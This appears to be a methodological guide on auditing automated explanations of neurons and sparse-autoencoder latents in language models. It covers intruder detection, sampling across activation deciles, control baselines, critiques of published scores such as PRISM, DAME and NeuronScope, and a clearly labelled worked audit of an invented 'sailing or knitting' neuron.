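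In other networks, what a unit responds to can change with activation strength in several ways. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the activations of units in an image classifier into five ranges and explained each range separately. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. By their count, which they call subjective, about 85% of 128 units responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the full range. In an earlier study of only the highest activations, the figure was 31%.

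The lowest activation range usually had no meaning. In 93% of units, its explanation was something like "black or blue or grey", and La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of explanation from untrained networks. The lowest range should therefore not count as a second concept unless it has a better explanation than these.

The strongest activations are also not always the clearest. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined how neurons in a small Llama model responded to news articles. One neuron was associated with science and technology, and the articles that produced close to its average activation for that category were about computer chips. Articles near the top of the category's range mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Those near the bottom included one about genetically altered marathon runners. These neurons have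 no natural zero, so a researcher who samples only the two ends could miss the main concept.

### Choosing the samples and comparing the explanations

A researcher can combine both checks in one procedure:

1. Choose at least three corpora that differ in kind, such as web pages, novels and code, and include the kind of text on which the explanation will be used. Keep them separate, so that one corpus can't supply all the top examples.
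2. Set the boundaries between deciles once, on the pooled activations. Otherwise the "highest decile" may mean different strengths in different corpora.
3. From each corpus, take the 20 top examples and further excerpts from the highest, middle and lowest deciles.
4. Run intruder detection on each group, with intruders from the same corpus. A judge could spot a Quora question among sentences from novels without noticing any concept.
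5. Have the explainer write an explanation for each group without seeing the others, and test every explanation on new excerpts from every group.

The top examples need their own group because they are a tiny part of the highest decile. Some recent work already samples at several activation strengths. *DECODE* (2026) uses five examples from each of four levels of strength. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows explainers up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile, and tests the explanations on separate articles.

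Some units will have too few examples in one of the corpora. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which used four corpora, sampled 2,000 latents of Apertus-8B to get about 250 active ones for each experiment. A lack of examples shows that the concept is rare in that corpus, but not that the explanation is wrong.

Testing explanations on one another's excerpts is more reliable than comparing their wording. "Questions about songs" and "requests to interpret lyrics" look different but would predict much the same texts. If each explanation works only on its own group, the unit probably has several meanings, or the groups have produced an illusion like the one in BERT. The explainer should then also be given excerpts from every group together, in case they share something not visible in any single group. If explanation A works on both groups and B only on its own, B is probably a narrower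 description of the same concept.

### A graded concept or a second one

Suppose the explanation "pets" works in the highest decile and fails in the lowest. The unit may respond more strongly the more an excerpt relates to pets, it may respond to something else at low strength, or its weak activations may follow no particular pattern. The test that gives Llama excerpts from different deciles can't distinguish the first two possibilities, because the weak excerpts would stand out in both cases. Testing the explanation in the middle decile is more informative.

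| Decile | Graded concept | Second concept | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Puppies, kittens | Puppies, kittens | Puppies, kittens |
| Middle | Ponies, goats | Some kittens, some kitchen tables | Some kittens, some unrelated words |
| Lowest | Foxes, wolves | Kitchen tables, cupboards | Mostly unrelated words |

The middle excerpts are intermediate cases if the concept is graded, and a mixture of two kinds if there is a second concept. Intruder detection within the lowest decile then distinguishes a second concept from noise, because an intruder stands out among tables and cupboards but not among unrelated words.

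The researcher can confirm the result by changing one word in a sentence, such as replacing "puppy" in "she looked at the puppy" with "pony", "wolf", "table" or "invoice". If the concept is graded, the activation should fall from "puppy" to "pony" to "wolf" and be near zero for "table". If furniture is a second concept, "table" should activate the unit weakly and "wolf" should not. If the weak activations are noise, neither word should stand out from "invoice" across a range of sentences.

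A judge who guesses on all 24 trials gets three or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 13% on a single latent could easily be due to chance.

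## Comparing scores with controls and between kinds of unit

The usual chance levels, such as 0.5 for an AUROC, account for guessing but not for two other ways an explanation can score well without finding a concept. It can be vague enough to suit almost any unit, or it can be a lucky attempt that a researcher kept as the best of several. To check for these problems, researchers use four main controls, which repeat the measurement where there is no real concept to find or where the explanation could be right only by accident.

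| Control | What the researcher changes | What the resulting score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | The explainer reads random texts instead of the unit's examples | What a fluent explanation of unrelated texts can earn |
| Shuffled explanations | Each unit gets an explanation written for another unit | What a plausible but wrong explanation can earn |
| Random network | Random numbers replace the weights of the network under study | How much of the score depends on what the network learned |
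| No explanation | The judge makes the same predictions without reading one | What the judge can work out from the texts alone |

### Explanations that should fail

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports the random-sentence and shuffled-explanation controls for 60 neurons of GPT-2 XL. PRISM produces five explanations for each neuron, one per group of similar excerpts. To score an explanation, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts to fit it, then calculated how often these activated the neuron more strongly than 1,000 unrelated texts did. In the random-sentence control, Gemini explained groups of random web excerpts with shuffled highlights.

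| AUROC | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the neuron's own examples | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Explanations of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explanations of other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Both controls score close to chance on average, as they should. But when Kopf and colleagues keep only the best of the five explanations for each neuron, their scores rise to 0.68 and 0.65, although the explanations are the same.

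Most of this rise is luck. If an explanation has nothing to do with the neuron, its AUROC on *m* generated texts and *n* unrelated texts varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)).

With 10 and 1,000 texts, the standard deviation is 0.09. The best of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.61. The best of 50 would average 0.71. The measured controls are somewhat higher than 0.61, perhaps because ten texts written to the same instructions are similar and tend to activate the neuron together or not at all.

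The best-of-five score of 0.85 is therefore 0.17 above the score for explanations of random sentences, not 0.35. PRISM's average is 0.11 above its own control score. Both differences are larger than the margins of error, so the real explanations contain information about the neurons, but much less than a score of 0.85 suggests.

The floor also affects the comparison with earlier work. Kopf and colleagues report that PRISM far outperforms the explanations that Bills and colleagues published for GPT-2 XL, with 0.85 against 0.64. But PRISM's 0.85 is for the best of five explanations, while Bills and colleagues published only one per neuron. PRISM's average of 0.65 is practically the same as theirs. Even the best of five explanations of random sentences scores 0.68, slightly higher than the single explanation GPT-4 wrote from the neuron's own top examples, though the difference is well within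 the margin of error. A fairer comparison would generate five explanations with each method, choose the best on one set of generated texts, and score it on another.

A known floor also makes middling scores easier to interpret. Kopf and colleagues repeated the procedure with excerpts from other parts of each neuron's range. Explanations from the top quarter of excerpts did as well as those from the top 1%. Explanations from the bottom quarter scored 0.69 for the best of five and 0.53 on average. Both figures almost exactly match the random-sentence control, so these excerpts were no more useful to Gemini than random text. Without the control, the 0.69 might have looked like partial success.

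With one explanation per unit, the baseline score is close to 0.5. Paulo and colleagues gave SAE latents randomly chosen explanations and found a median accuracy of 0.51 in both fuzzing and detection, while the real explanations scored 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. The middle half of the detection scores for random explanations runs from 0.45 to 0.58, so a detection score of 0.57 for one latent is little evidence that its explanation is right.

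Paulo and colleagues also explained the latents of an untrained SAE, whose directions were random. The median scores were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, hardly better than for random explanations. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns in the top sentences of random directions as often as in those of neurons. The two results are compatible because Paulo and colleagues tested the explanations on excerpts from every decile, where a pattern that holds only among the top examples would fail.

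### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

One control is an untrained SAE, whose latents are random. Another is an SAE trained normally on a randomised network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the second control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, with models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They used the models' weights from before training, and also versions with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 latents from each SAE, and scored the explanations by fuzzing and detection.

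The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest. The difference in the smallest model agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who had earlier found a clear difference in a single-layer network. So the control does not always score high, but it can in the larger models that researchers most want to explain.

The explanation scores were also poor at detecting a bad SAE. For the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with far fewer latents than usual, only four of which could be active on each token. It reproduced the layer's activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its explanations scored about as well.

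Heap and colleagues also tested a version in which almost any explanation should fail. A language model first looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced the embeddings with fresh random numbers at every position, so the same token had a different embedding each time it occurred. The scores fell nearly to chance. The pipeline therefore does not give every explanation a high score, and the random networks must contain some regularity that the latents respond to.

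Much of the information in a random model's activations is probably token identity. Random layers scramble an embedding but do not erase it, so "trainers" leaves a recognisable trace wherever it occurs, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. Heap and colleagues publish examples from random versions of the largest model.

| Token in the top examples | Where it occurs | Explanation, shortened |
|---|---|---|
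| "trainers" | A tennis club, training simulators, Asics shoes | People who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations |
| "Stark" | Starkville, Tony Stark, a company called Stark Raving Solutions | People or entities with authority over something |
| "lat" | latimes.com, "superlativeness", the surname Dovlatov | "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts" |

The explanations are poor, but these top examples are coherent at the level of spelling. The explanation "the token 'trainers'" fits all the published examples for that latent and almost no other text. The latent would probably also score high on an intruder test, since every excerpt except the intruder would have the same highlighted word. A network could produce these results without ever having learned what a trainer is, or even that the word is a noun.

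Heap and colleagues suggest a more general reason in terms of superposition. Suppose that the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of mostly zeros and each column of *D* is a direction. If the layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The directions have changed, but the sparse list *z* is the same, so an SAE may still recover it. Real layers also apply non-linear functions. In small experiments, random networks with such functions preserved sparse structure, and they also produced output that looked sparse when the input had no such structure. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in language models.

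To measure how far a latent depends on single tokens, they calculate its token entropy. If *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ.

A latent that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. The invented pet neuron, which activates about equally on "puppy", "kitten", "hamster" and "terrier", has an entropy of almost 2 bits.

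| Version of the network | Token entropy | Relation to explanation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Rises in later layers | Some latents have both high entropy and high scores |
| Random weights | Usually lower | Scores fall as entropy rises |
| Random embeddings at every position | High throughout | Scores are low throughout |

Latents with high entropy and high scores are the best evidence that training has added something. They activate on many different words, yet a short explanation still predicts where they activate. The average score doesn't reveal them, because latents that detect single words are easy to explain and raise the average in both random and trained networks.

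Entropy is only a rough guide to what a network has learned. A latent that activates on "stop" only after a negation has an entropy of 0, even though it also depends on the negation. High entropy can also be noise, as the version with random embeddings shows. A more direct check would be to compare the explanation's score with that of a rule that looks only at the token, as Jedryszek and Crook did with amino acids. If "activates on the word 'stop'" predicts the latent as well as the full explanation does on texts that include "please stop now", mentioning the negation doesn't improve the prediction.

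The "trainers" latent is a legitimate success if a researcher wants to know only whether a latent's examples belong together. But a high average score is not enough to show that the network has learned a concept. A researcher who claims this should also report the same score for a randomised copy of the network as a control.

### What the judge can predict without the explanation

A judge might also do well without relying on the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in a related task, in which a language model is given explanations of a text classifier's behaviour and predicts its output. The classifiers had been trained on tasks such as recognising a person's profession from a short biography.

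The classifier mislabeled half of the test texts, so a judge who always gave the correct label would agree with it 50% of the time. Yet judges who saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes agreed with it more than 70% of the time on several datasets. They must have reproduced at least 40% of its errors, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably the texts that misled the classifier often misled the judges in the same way.

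Explanations raised the scores only slightly with three of the four judge models and lowered them with the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The content of an explanation did not always affect the score. Two methods both scored 0.712 for a classifier that had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, although one associated dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while the other listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class.

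One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the judge cannot rely on general knowledge. Poché and colleagues then tried an explanation that only linked each label to the real name of its class, such as "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier makes its decisions, but it scored higher than every genuine method because it revealed what the labels meant.

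Poché and colleagues do not conclude that the judges ignored the explanations, which helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The result applies only partly to neurons, because a judge can guess from prior knowledge that a biography mentioning teeth belongs to a dentist, but not what neuron 3815 responds to.

Tests of neuron explanations may contain other clues, however. In fuzzing, for example, the correct highlights may tend to fall on informative words and the incorrect ones on words like "of". Shuffled explanations can fail to reveal such a clue, because a judge who faithfully applies a wrong explanation will reject nearly every excerpt and have a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, even if the highlights alone would have revealed the answers. A judge with no explanation can use the highlights. Researchers should therefore run both controls and report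 how far the real explanations exceed the higher of the two.

### Are latents easier to explain than neurons?

These controls also help compare neurons with SAE latents, since researchers train SAEs largely in the hope that latents will be easier to explain. Paulo and colleagues found that latents are much easier to explain than neurons. Neurons scored higher when the researchers counted only the most active ones on each token, but still well below latents. Kopf and colleagues used PRISM scores and reached the opposite conclusion.

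| AUROC | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 Small, latents | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gemma Scope, latents | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The two teams measured different things. PRISM's test uses texts written to fit an explanation, so it asks whether a concept activates the unit, and not whether the concept accounts for most of the unit's activity. Suppose that a neuron responds equally often to five unrelated concepts, and that one of PRISM's explanations names one of them correctly. All ten generated texts activate the neuron, so the AUROC can be close to 1. In a detection test like that of Paulo and colleagues, the same explanation fits only a fifth of the activating excerpts. Even if it fits none of the others, its balanced accuracy is

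(0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6.

Keeping the best of five explanations increases the difference, because PRISM can score well on a neuron with several concepts by identifying any one of them. For a latent that responds to a single narrow concept, it has to identify that one. If the latent activates only on suburbs of Chicago and the explanation is "American suburbs", nearly all the generated texts may fail to activate it.

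PRISM's formula may also put latents at a disadvantage, because as printed it counts ties as 0, and latents produce many ties. The Gemma Scope average of 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.46) suggests that it does, since useless explanations should score 0.5. If 14% of the latents were inactive on every text and the explanations of the rest were useless, the average would be 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43. A difference in style or length between the generated and unrelated texts could also bring the average below 0.5, so the formula may not be the cause.

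PRISM's other measure, the mean activation difference, is higher for latents. For the best of five explanations, it averages 6.0 and 5.3 for the two sets of latents, compared with 3.0 and 1.2 for the neurons. But the standard deviations for latents are 41 and 19, so a few latents with very large values probably account for much of the average. The two measures are consistent with a set of latents in which many are inactive on the generated texts and a few respond very strongly.

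Choosing the examples is another problem for rare latents. If a latent activates on one token in 100,000, scattered at random, it is active in only about 0.5% of PRISM's 512-token excerpts. PRISM takes its examples from the top 1% of excerpts, half of which will contain no activation, so it will form its groups partly from texts unrelated to the latent. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by sampling only excerpts in which the latent is active.

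Kopf and colleagues also did not compare neurons and latents from the same model. The best-of-five scores differ by 0.14 between GPT-2 XL's neurons and Llama's neurons, and by the same amount between Llama's neurons and GPT-2 Small's latents. The choice of model could therefore affect the scores as much as the kind of unit does.

The tests used by Paulo and colleagues may favour latents, because a latent is exactly zero on most text, while a neuron's many faint activations count against its explanation. Their adjustment for sparse activity should reduce this advantage, but latents still scored higher. Intruder detection, which needs no explanation, also favours latents. In the Gemma experiment by Bağcı and colleagues, the latents of one SAE scored above chance, while neurons scored almost exactly at chance. The evidence therefore suggests that latents are more likely than neurons to respond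 to one concept, and PRISM's results do little to change this.

It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from latents that detect single words, which are easy to explain and also occur in random networks. A researcher could test this by taking neurons and latents from the same layer, setting thresholds so that both are active equally often, and comparing only units with similar token entropy. Running the same comparison on a randomised copy of the network would show how much of the difference is due to training.

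### Are the most dominant latents less coherent?

An average over latents also treats them all as equally important, although a few account for much of an SAE's activity. Zhang and Wang measure this with dominance. On a token *x*, the dominance of latent *i* is its share of the total activation,

*ρ*ᵢ(*x*) = |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| / Σⱼ |*f*ⱼ(*x*)|.

If three latents are active with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's overall dominance is the average of this value over many tokens. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, which had thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active typically supplied 7.8% of the activation.

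Zhang and Wang ranked latents by dominance in more than 600 SAEs and sampled 20 from each quarter of the ranking. In their DAME test, a judge reads an explanation and ranks three excerpts by how strongly they should activate the latent. The judge ranked all three excerpts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% of the time for the other three quarters.

This gap is well established but small. With so many SAEs, a difference this consistent would arise by chance less than one time in ten million. But each latent gets 20 questions, so a gap of 2.3 percentage points is less than half a question per latent. The dominant quarter scored lower in only 65% of the SAEs. In a single SAE, the comparison uses 400 questions about dominant latents and 1,200 about the others. Even if all the answers were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.8 points,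 which is larger than the gap.

The average also conceals differences between types of SAE, which limit the number of active latents in different ways.

| Type of SAE | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Gap between the top quarter and the rest, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | 72.3% | −3.2 |
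| Standard | 60.5% | 62.1% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 58.0% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | 60.6% | +1.7 |

The gaps of five or six points for BatchTopK and TopK are large enough to matter. The positive gaps for JumpReLU and Gated are not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that these SAEs allowed too many latents to be active at once. JumpReLU had the largest deficit in their experiments with artificial data, where they controlled the number of active latents.

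Zhang and Wang conclude from the lower scores of dominant latents that these latents are less monosemantic. Lower scores could also mean that their concepts are harder to put into words, or that the questions are harder. If a latent is active on nearly all text, for example, the judge has no inactive excerpt to put last. Zhang and Wang therefore compared latents that were active about equally often, and dominant latents still scored lower. The gap also persisted with longer explanations and, in six SAEs, with a second explainer and judge. The best evidence for their conclusion comes from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, where no language model was involved. Dominant latents in these SAEs were less likely to be active for only one concept.

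A control without explanations would make the DAME scores easier to interpret. Zhang and Wang describe example A as the strongest and example C as the weakest, so the correct answer is always A, B, C unless their code shuffles the examples first. Without shuffling, a judge that tends to answer in alphabetical order would do much better than the one in six expected from guessing. In their test on 80 synthetic units, the correct explanation always beat a reversed one. This shows that the judge uses the explanation, but not how well it would do without one. The control should cover each quarter separately, because a clue that is more common among the less dominant latents would produce a gap by itself.

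Dominant latents also duplicate one another more often. Zhang and Wang treat two latents as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. In the typical SAE, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average for all active latents. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, one latent activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common, but adding either direction to the network's activations made the same next word more likely by a similar amount. Both latents could pass a coherence test, and an average over latents would count them as two successes even though their effects on the output are similar.

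Giving dominant latents more weight would not change the average DAME score much. The average is about 63.5% when the four quarters are weighted equally, and it would fall only to 61.8% if the most dominant quarter received all the weight. However, DAME leaves out rare latents, so even the "less dominant" latents in this comparison are fairly common. The gap between dominant latents and the rarest ones in an SAE could therefore be larger or smaller than 2.3 points.

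## Deciding which explanation to record

After running these tests, a researcher has several scores for each unit and has to turn them into one entry. The researcher has to consider the results of different tests together, because a good predictive score can't settle what the entry should be. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives conditions that any measure of polysemanticity should meet and uses them to check several measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. In these checks, the automated score of Paulo and colleagues did worse than far simpler measures.

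### Five possible outcomes

In the table, an explanation "beats the controls" if it scores clearly higher than both an explanation written for another unit and no explanation at all. The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference counts as clear.

| Outcome | Intruder test | Prediction on new text | What to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | The judge nearly always finds the intruder, even with only two activating excerpts | One phrase beats the controls at every strength, and no list does much better | The phrase, at a stated level of detail |
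| A graded concept | The judge does well within each decile | One phrase fits the strong excerpts, and the weaker ones are milder cases of it | The phrase, plus a description of the milder cases |
| Several separate concepts | The judge often finds the intruder, but sometimes picks an excerpt from a minority concept | A list does clearly better than the best single phrase | A numbered list, with the share of examples for each item |
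| Coherent but hard to describe | The judge usually finds the intruder | No explanation beats the controls | No phrase, only the examples and the intruder score |
| No coherent concept found | The judge does little better than guessing | No explanation beats the controls | "No common pattern found", and what the researcher searched |

Before recording a unit as coherent but hard to describe, the researcher should check that the highlights didn't reveal the intruder, and try a second explainer. Publishing the examples may help later readers find the pattern, as Bricken and colleagues did when they decoded the base64 strings.

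If no explanation beats the controls, the researcher should not record one, however sensible it sounds. Neuronpedia lists two labels for one latent of Gemma 2 2B, "con" and "science/tech", both beside an excerpt about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". One label apparently describes the spelling of a word and the other the topic of the passage. Choosing the one that sounds better would be a guess, but both are easy to test. A wrong label can also affect later explanations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trained a new explainer on Neuronpedia's default explanations, and that explainer could learn to make similar mistakes.

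Sometimes there are too few trials to choose an outcome. Paulo and Belrose sort latents into bands 20 percentage points wide, from uninterpretable (below 20%) to very highly interpretable (80% or more). If a judge is right in 12 of 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 55% to 93%, which covers parts of three bands. The right entry is then "undecided" until the researcher has run more trials.

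### Repairing an explanation with NeuronScope

If a single phrase fails because the unit responds to several concepts, the researcher can try to divide it. *NeuronScope* automates this in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the excerpts on which the neuron is most active and writes several broad explanations.
2. GPT-4o splits these explanations into single claims, each beginning with words such as "This neuron activates when".
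3. HDBSCAN groups similar claims by their embeddings. The claim nearest the centre of each group represents the group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each representative claim in up to five rounds, with eight versions per round. It sees the earlier versions and their scores, and the method keeps the version with the highest score.

The scores are correlations from simulation. The experiments covered three models, with four layers per model and the 200 most frequently active neurons per layer. The table shows the published results averaged over the four layers.

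| Model | Explanations per neuron | Score without rewriting | Score with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Rewriting raised the score in all 12 layers, by about 0.05 in Llama and 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. The paper's abstract claims an improvement over "single-pass baselines", but the only baseline with a score is NeuronScope without step 4. The comparison with the method of Choi and colleagues shows the two methods' descriptions of five neurons side by side, without scores. Both versions in the table divide the explanation in the same way, so the scores show the effect of rewriting but not whether dividing an explanation helps.

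The gain is also unlikely to come from finding better concepts, because step 3 fixes the groups before the rewriting starts. It could come from more precise wording or from longer text. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, the six explanations grew from about 95 words to about 146. Some of the new words are informative, such as those placing the plus sign in "code diffs" (listings of changes to a program). Others, such as "precisely" and "maximally", don't help the simulator predict where the neuron activates. The experiments did not control for length, but extra words improved scores only slightly in Zhang and Wang's DAME test, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

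Luck is a more serious concern, because the method chooses among as many as 40 new versions of each explanation and the paper does not mention a separate set of texts for the final scores. A drop of 0.04, like the one Choi and colleagues found on new texts, would remove about three quarters of the gain in Llama and two fifths of the gain in Qwen. To separate these causes, a researcher could have GPT-4o write 40 versions of similar length without seeing any scores, keep the best one, and compare it with NeuronScope's version on new texts.

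NeuronScope also groups claims about the excerpts rather than the excerpts themselves. If GPT-4o words one claim in several ways, those versions will probably form a group, but HDBSCAN may discard a correct claim that appears only once. Three of the six explanations of neuron 8893 concern the "#" symbol or the start of a code comment, so the number of explanations does not equal the number of concepts. Grouping the excerpts first and then explaining each group is safer.

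*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* repairs explanations differently, by searching for near misses and using them to test whether an explanation is too broad.

### An audit of an invented neuron

This example uses an invented neuron and invented numbers. The neuron counts as active when its activation exceeds a fixed threshold, which happens in 1% of excerpts from a web corpus. An explainer reads the 20 excerpts that activate it most and writes "sailing". As a quick check, the researcher gives a judge this explanation, the next ten excerpts by activation, and ten random ones. The judge classifies 19 of the 20 excerpts correctly. "Sailing" therefore scores 0.95, and the researcher could easily record it without further testing.

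The researcher instead draws 40 new excerpts, four from each decile of the neuron's activations above the threshold, and runs intruder detection. Each trial mixes four of the 40 excerpts with one that does not activate the neuron. The judge finds the intruder in 40 of 60 trials, or 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 77%. The interval would be somewhat wider if it allowed for the choice of the 40 excerpts. Guessing would succeed in 20% of trials, so many of the excerpts must have something in common. But an ideal judge would score 75% if the excerpts were an even mixture of two concepts, and that is within the interval.

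The judge's mistakes are more informative. In the 20 trials it got wrong, it chose an excerpt about knitting 12 times, one of two miscellaneous excerpts five times, and an excerpt about sailing three times. This suggests that knitting is a minority concept.

To check, the researcher clusters the excerpts, using a short passage from each that ends at the token where the neuron is most active. HDBSCAN forms three groups, with 15 excerpts about yacht races, 12 about knitting and 11 about sailing holidays, and leaves two excerpts ungrouped. A judge compares the groups in pairs and decides that the races and holidays share a concept but that knitting is separate. This gives 26 excerpts about sailing and 12 about knitting.

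Only one of the knitting excerpts comes from the top two deciles, which explains why the explainer missed the concept. The middle deciles contain clear cases of both sailing and knitting and nothing in between, so knitting is a second concept rather than a milder form of sailing. Both activities involve cord and knots, so the researcher also tries "tie your shoelaces" and "coil the cable". The neuron is inactive on both phrases, so a shared concept of cord or knots is unlikely.

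The researcher then tests the explanations on held-out text. To measure recall, a judge decides which of 200 new activating excerpts, 20 from each decile, fit each explanation. To measure precision, the researcher finds 100 new excerpts that fit each explanation and counts how many activate the neuron.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sailing" | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
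| "Hobbies" | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| "Sailing, or knitting" | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

"Sailing" fails at the recall step because it misses 72 of the 200 activating excerpts. The quick check could not show this because its activating excerpts all came from the top of the range. "Hobbies" covers most of both concepts, but it also fits a lot of text that does not activate the neuron. The divided explanation does much better than either phrase. "Knitting" has a precision of 0.80 when tested alone, so the neuron does respond to knitting.

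A two-part explanation has more chances to be right than a single phrase. The researcher therefore tests 50 two-part explanations written for other neurons as a control. Their average F1 is 0.02 and the highest is 0.11, so having two parts can't account for a score of 0.90.

Most of the knitting excerpts that do not activate the neuron turn out to be shop listings for knitted clothes. The researcher could change "knitting" to "knitting by hand", but would then need new texts to test the new wording. It is simpler to record the exception:

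> This neuron activates on two separate concepts, sailing (about 64% of activating excerpts) and knitting (about 29%). The knitting excerpts are mostly below the top two activation deciles. No pattern was found in the other 7%. The neuron is usually inactive on shop listings for knitted clothes.

The researcher writes "activates on" rather than "represents" in the entry because the audit didn't test the neuron's effects. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activations also affects the model's behaviour related to both concepts. To call this neuron polysemantic, the researcher would have to change its activation on texts about sailing and knitting and measure how the model's output changes.

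### What to publish with an explanation

A score is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanations, and compared the effects on scores with the effect of changing the SAE. It concluded that these procedural choices dominate the variation in scores. Two explanations may therefore score 0.7 and 0.8 only because researchers used different corpora.

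A description can also score well on one measure and fail on another. *FADE* (2025) uses four measures and found in experiments that methods relying on one metric often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. Clarity tests whether texts written from the description activate the unit. Responsiveness and purity use real texts to test how well the description matches what activates the unit. Faithfulness tests whether changing the unit changes the model's output as the description predicts.

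The calculation can also hide problems. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which applies these measures, a judge rates how well each text matches the description as 0, 1 or 2, and the method discards every text rated 1 before calculating responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. A vague description may produce many of these partial matches, so researchers should also report how many texts they discarded.

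The table lists what should accompany an explanation, the entries for the invented neuron, and what appears on the Neuronpedia pages for several neurons and latents.

| Item | Invented neuron | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Web pages, with the neuron active in 1% of excerpts | For latents, the dataset, the number and length of the passages, and how often the latent is active |
| Sampling rule | Four excerpts from each decile | The name of the explanation method, with some settings on a separate page |
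| Share of examples covered | 93% of 200 held-out activating excerpts | Not shown |
| Scores and controls | F1 of 0.90, against 0.02 for the control; intruder score of 67% (54% to 77%) | A score for some explanations, with no control beside it |
| Known exceptions | Shop listings for knitted clothes; 7% of activating excerpts unexplained | No separate field, but users can comment |

Information about the corpus is useful for estimating how many tokens a latent was active on. For one latent of Gemma 2 27B, Neuronpedia lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens and an activation density of 0.036%. If the density refers to those passages, the latent was active on about 1,100 of their 3.1 million tokens.

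The scores are less helpful. The first explanation for this latent, "anthropomorphic, microbiological", is marked "No Scores". A longer explanation below it, about scientific terms in biology, has an average score of 76. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, scores go up to 100, and clicking on one shows how the site calculated it. The method matters because the same number means different things in different tests. For fuzzing, Neuronpedia reports balanced accuracy, so guessing scores about 50, and 76 is roughly halfway between chance and a perfect score. If the score is a correlation, guessing scores about zero.

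Many explanations have no score. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says the site covers 8.6 million neurons in ten models, with explanations from community researchers. Neuronpedia shows two unscored explanations for the first neuron in GPT-2 Small. GPT-4 Turbo described words for "personal names or locations", while GPT-5 described mentions of a particular NBA player and sequences of repeated numerals. GPT-5's explanation would belong under "several separate concepts" if both parts passed a test, but the page gives no evidence for either.

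Visitors to Neuronpedia can check explanations of latents themselves. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* warns that top examples can be misleading and says that testing latents on new text is crucial. One latent of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia has the explanations "numbers indicating points being scored in different contexts" and "instances of the word 'score'". Testing it on "they won by 12 points" and "she lost the score of the symphony" would help considerably in deciding between them. A researcher who runs such a test should publish the sentences and their activations with the explanation, so that readers can see what it rules out.
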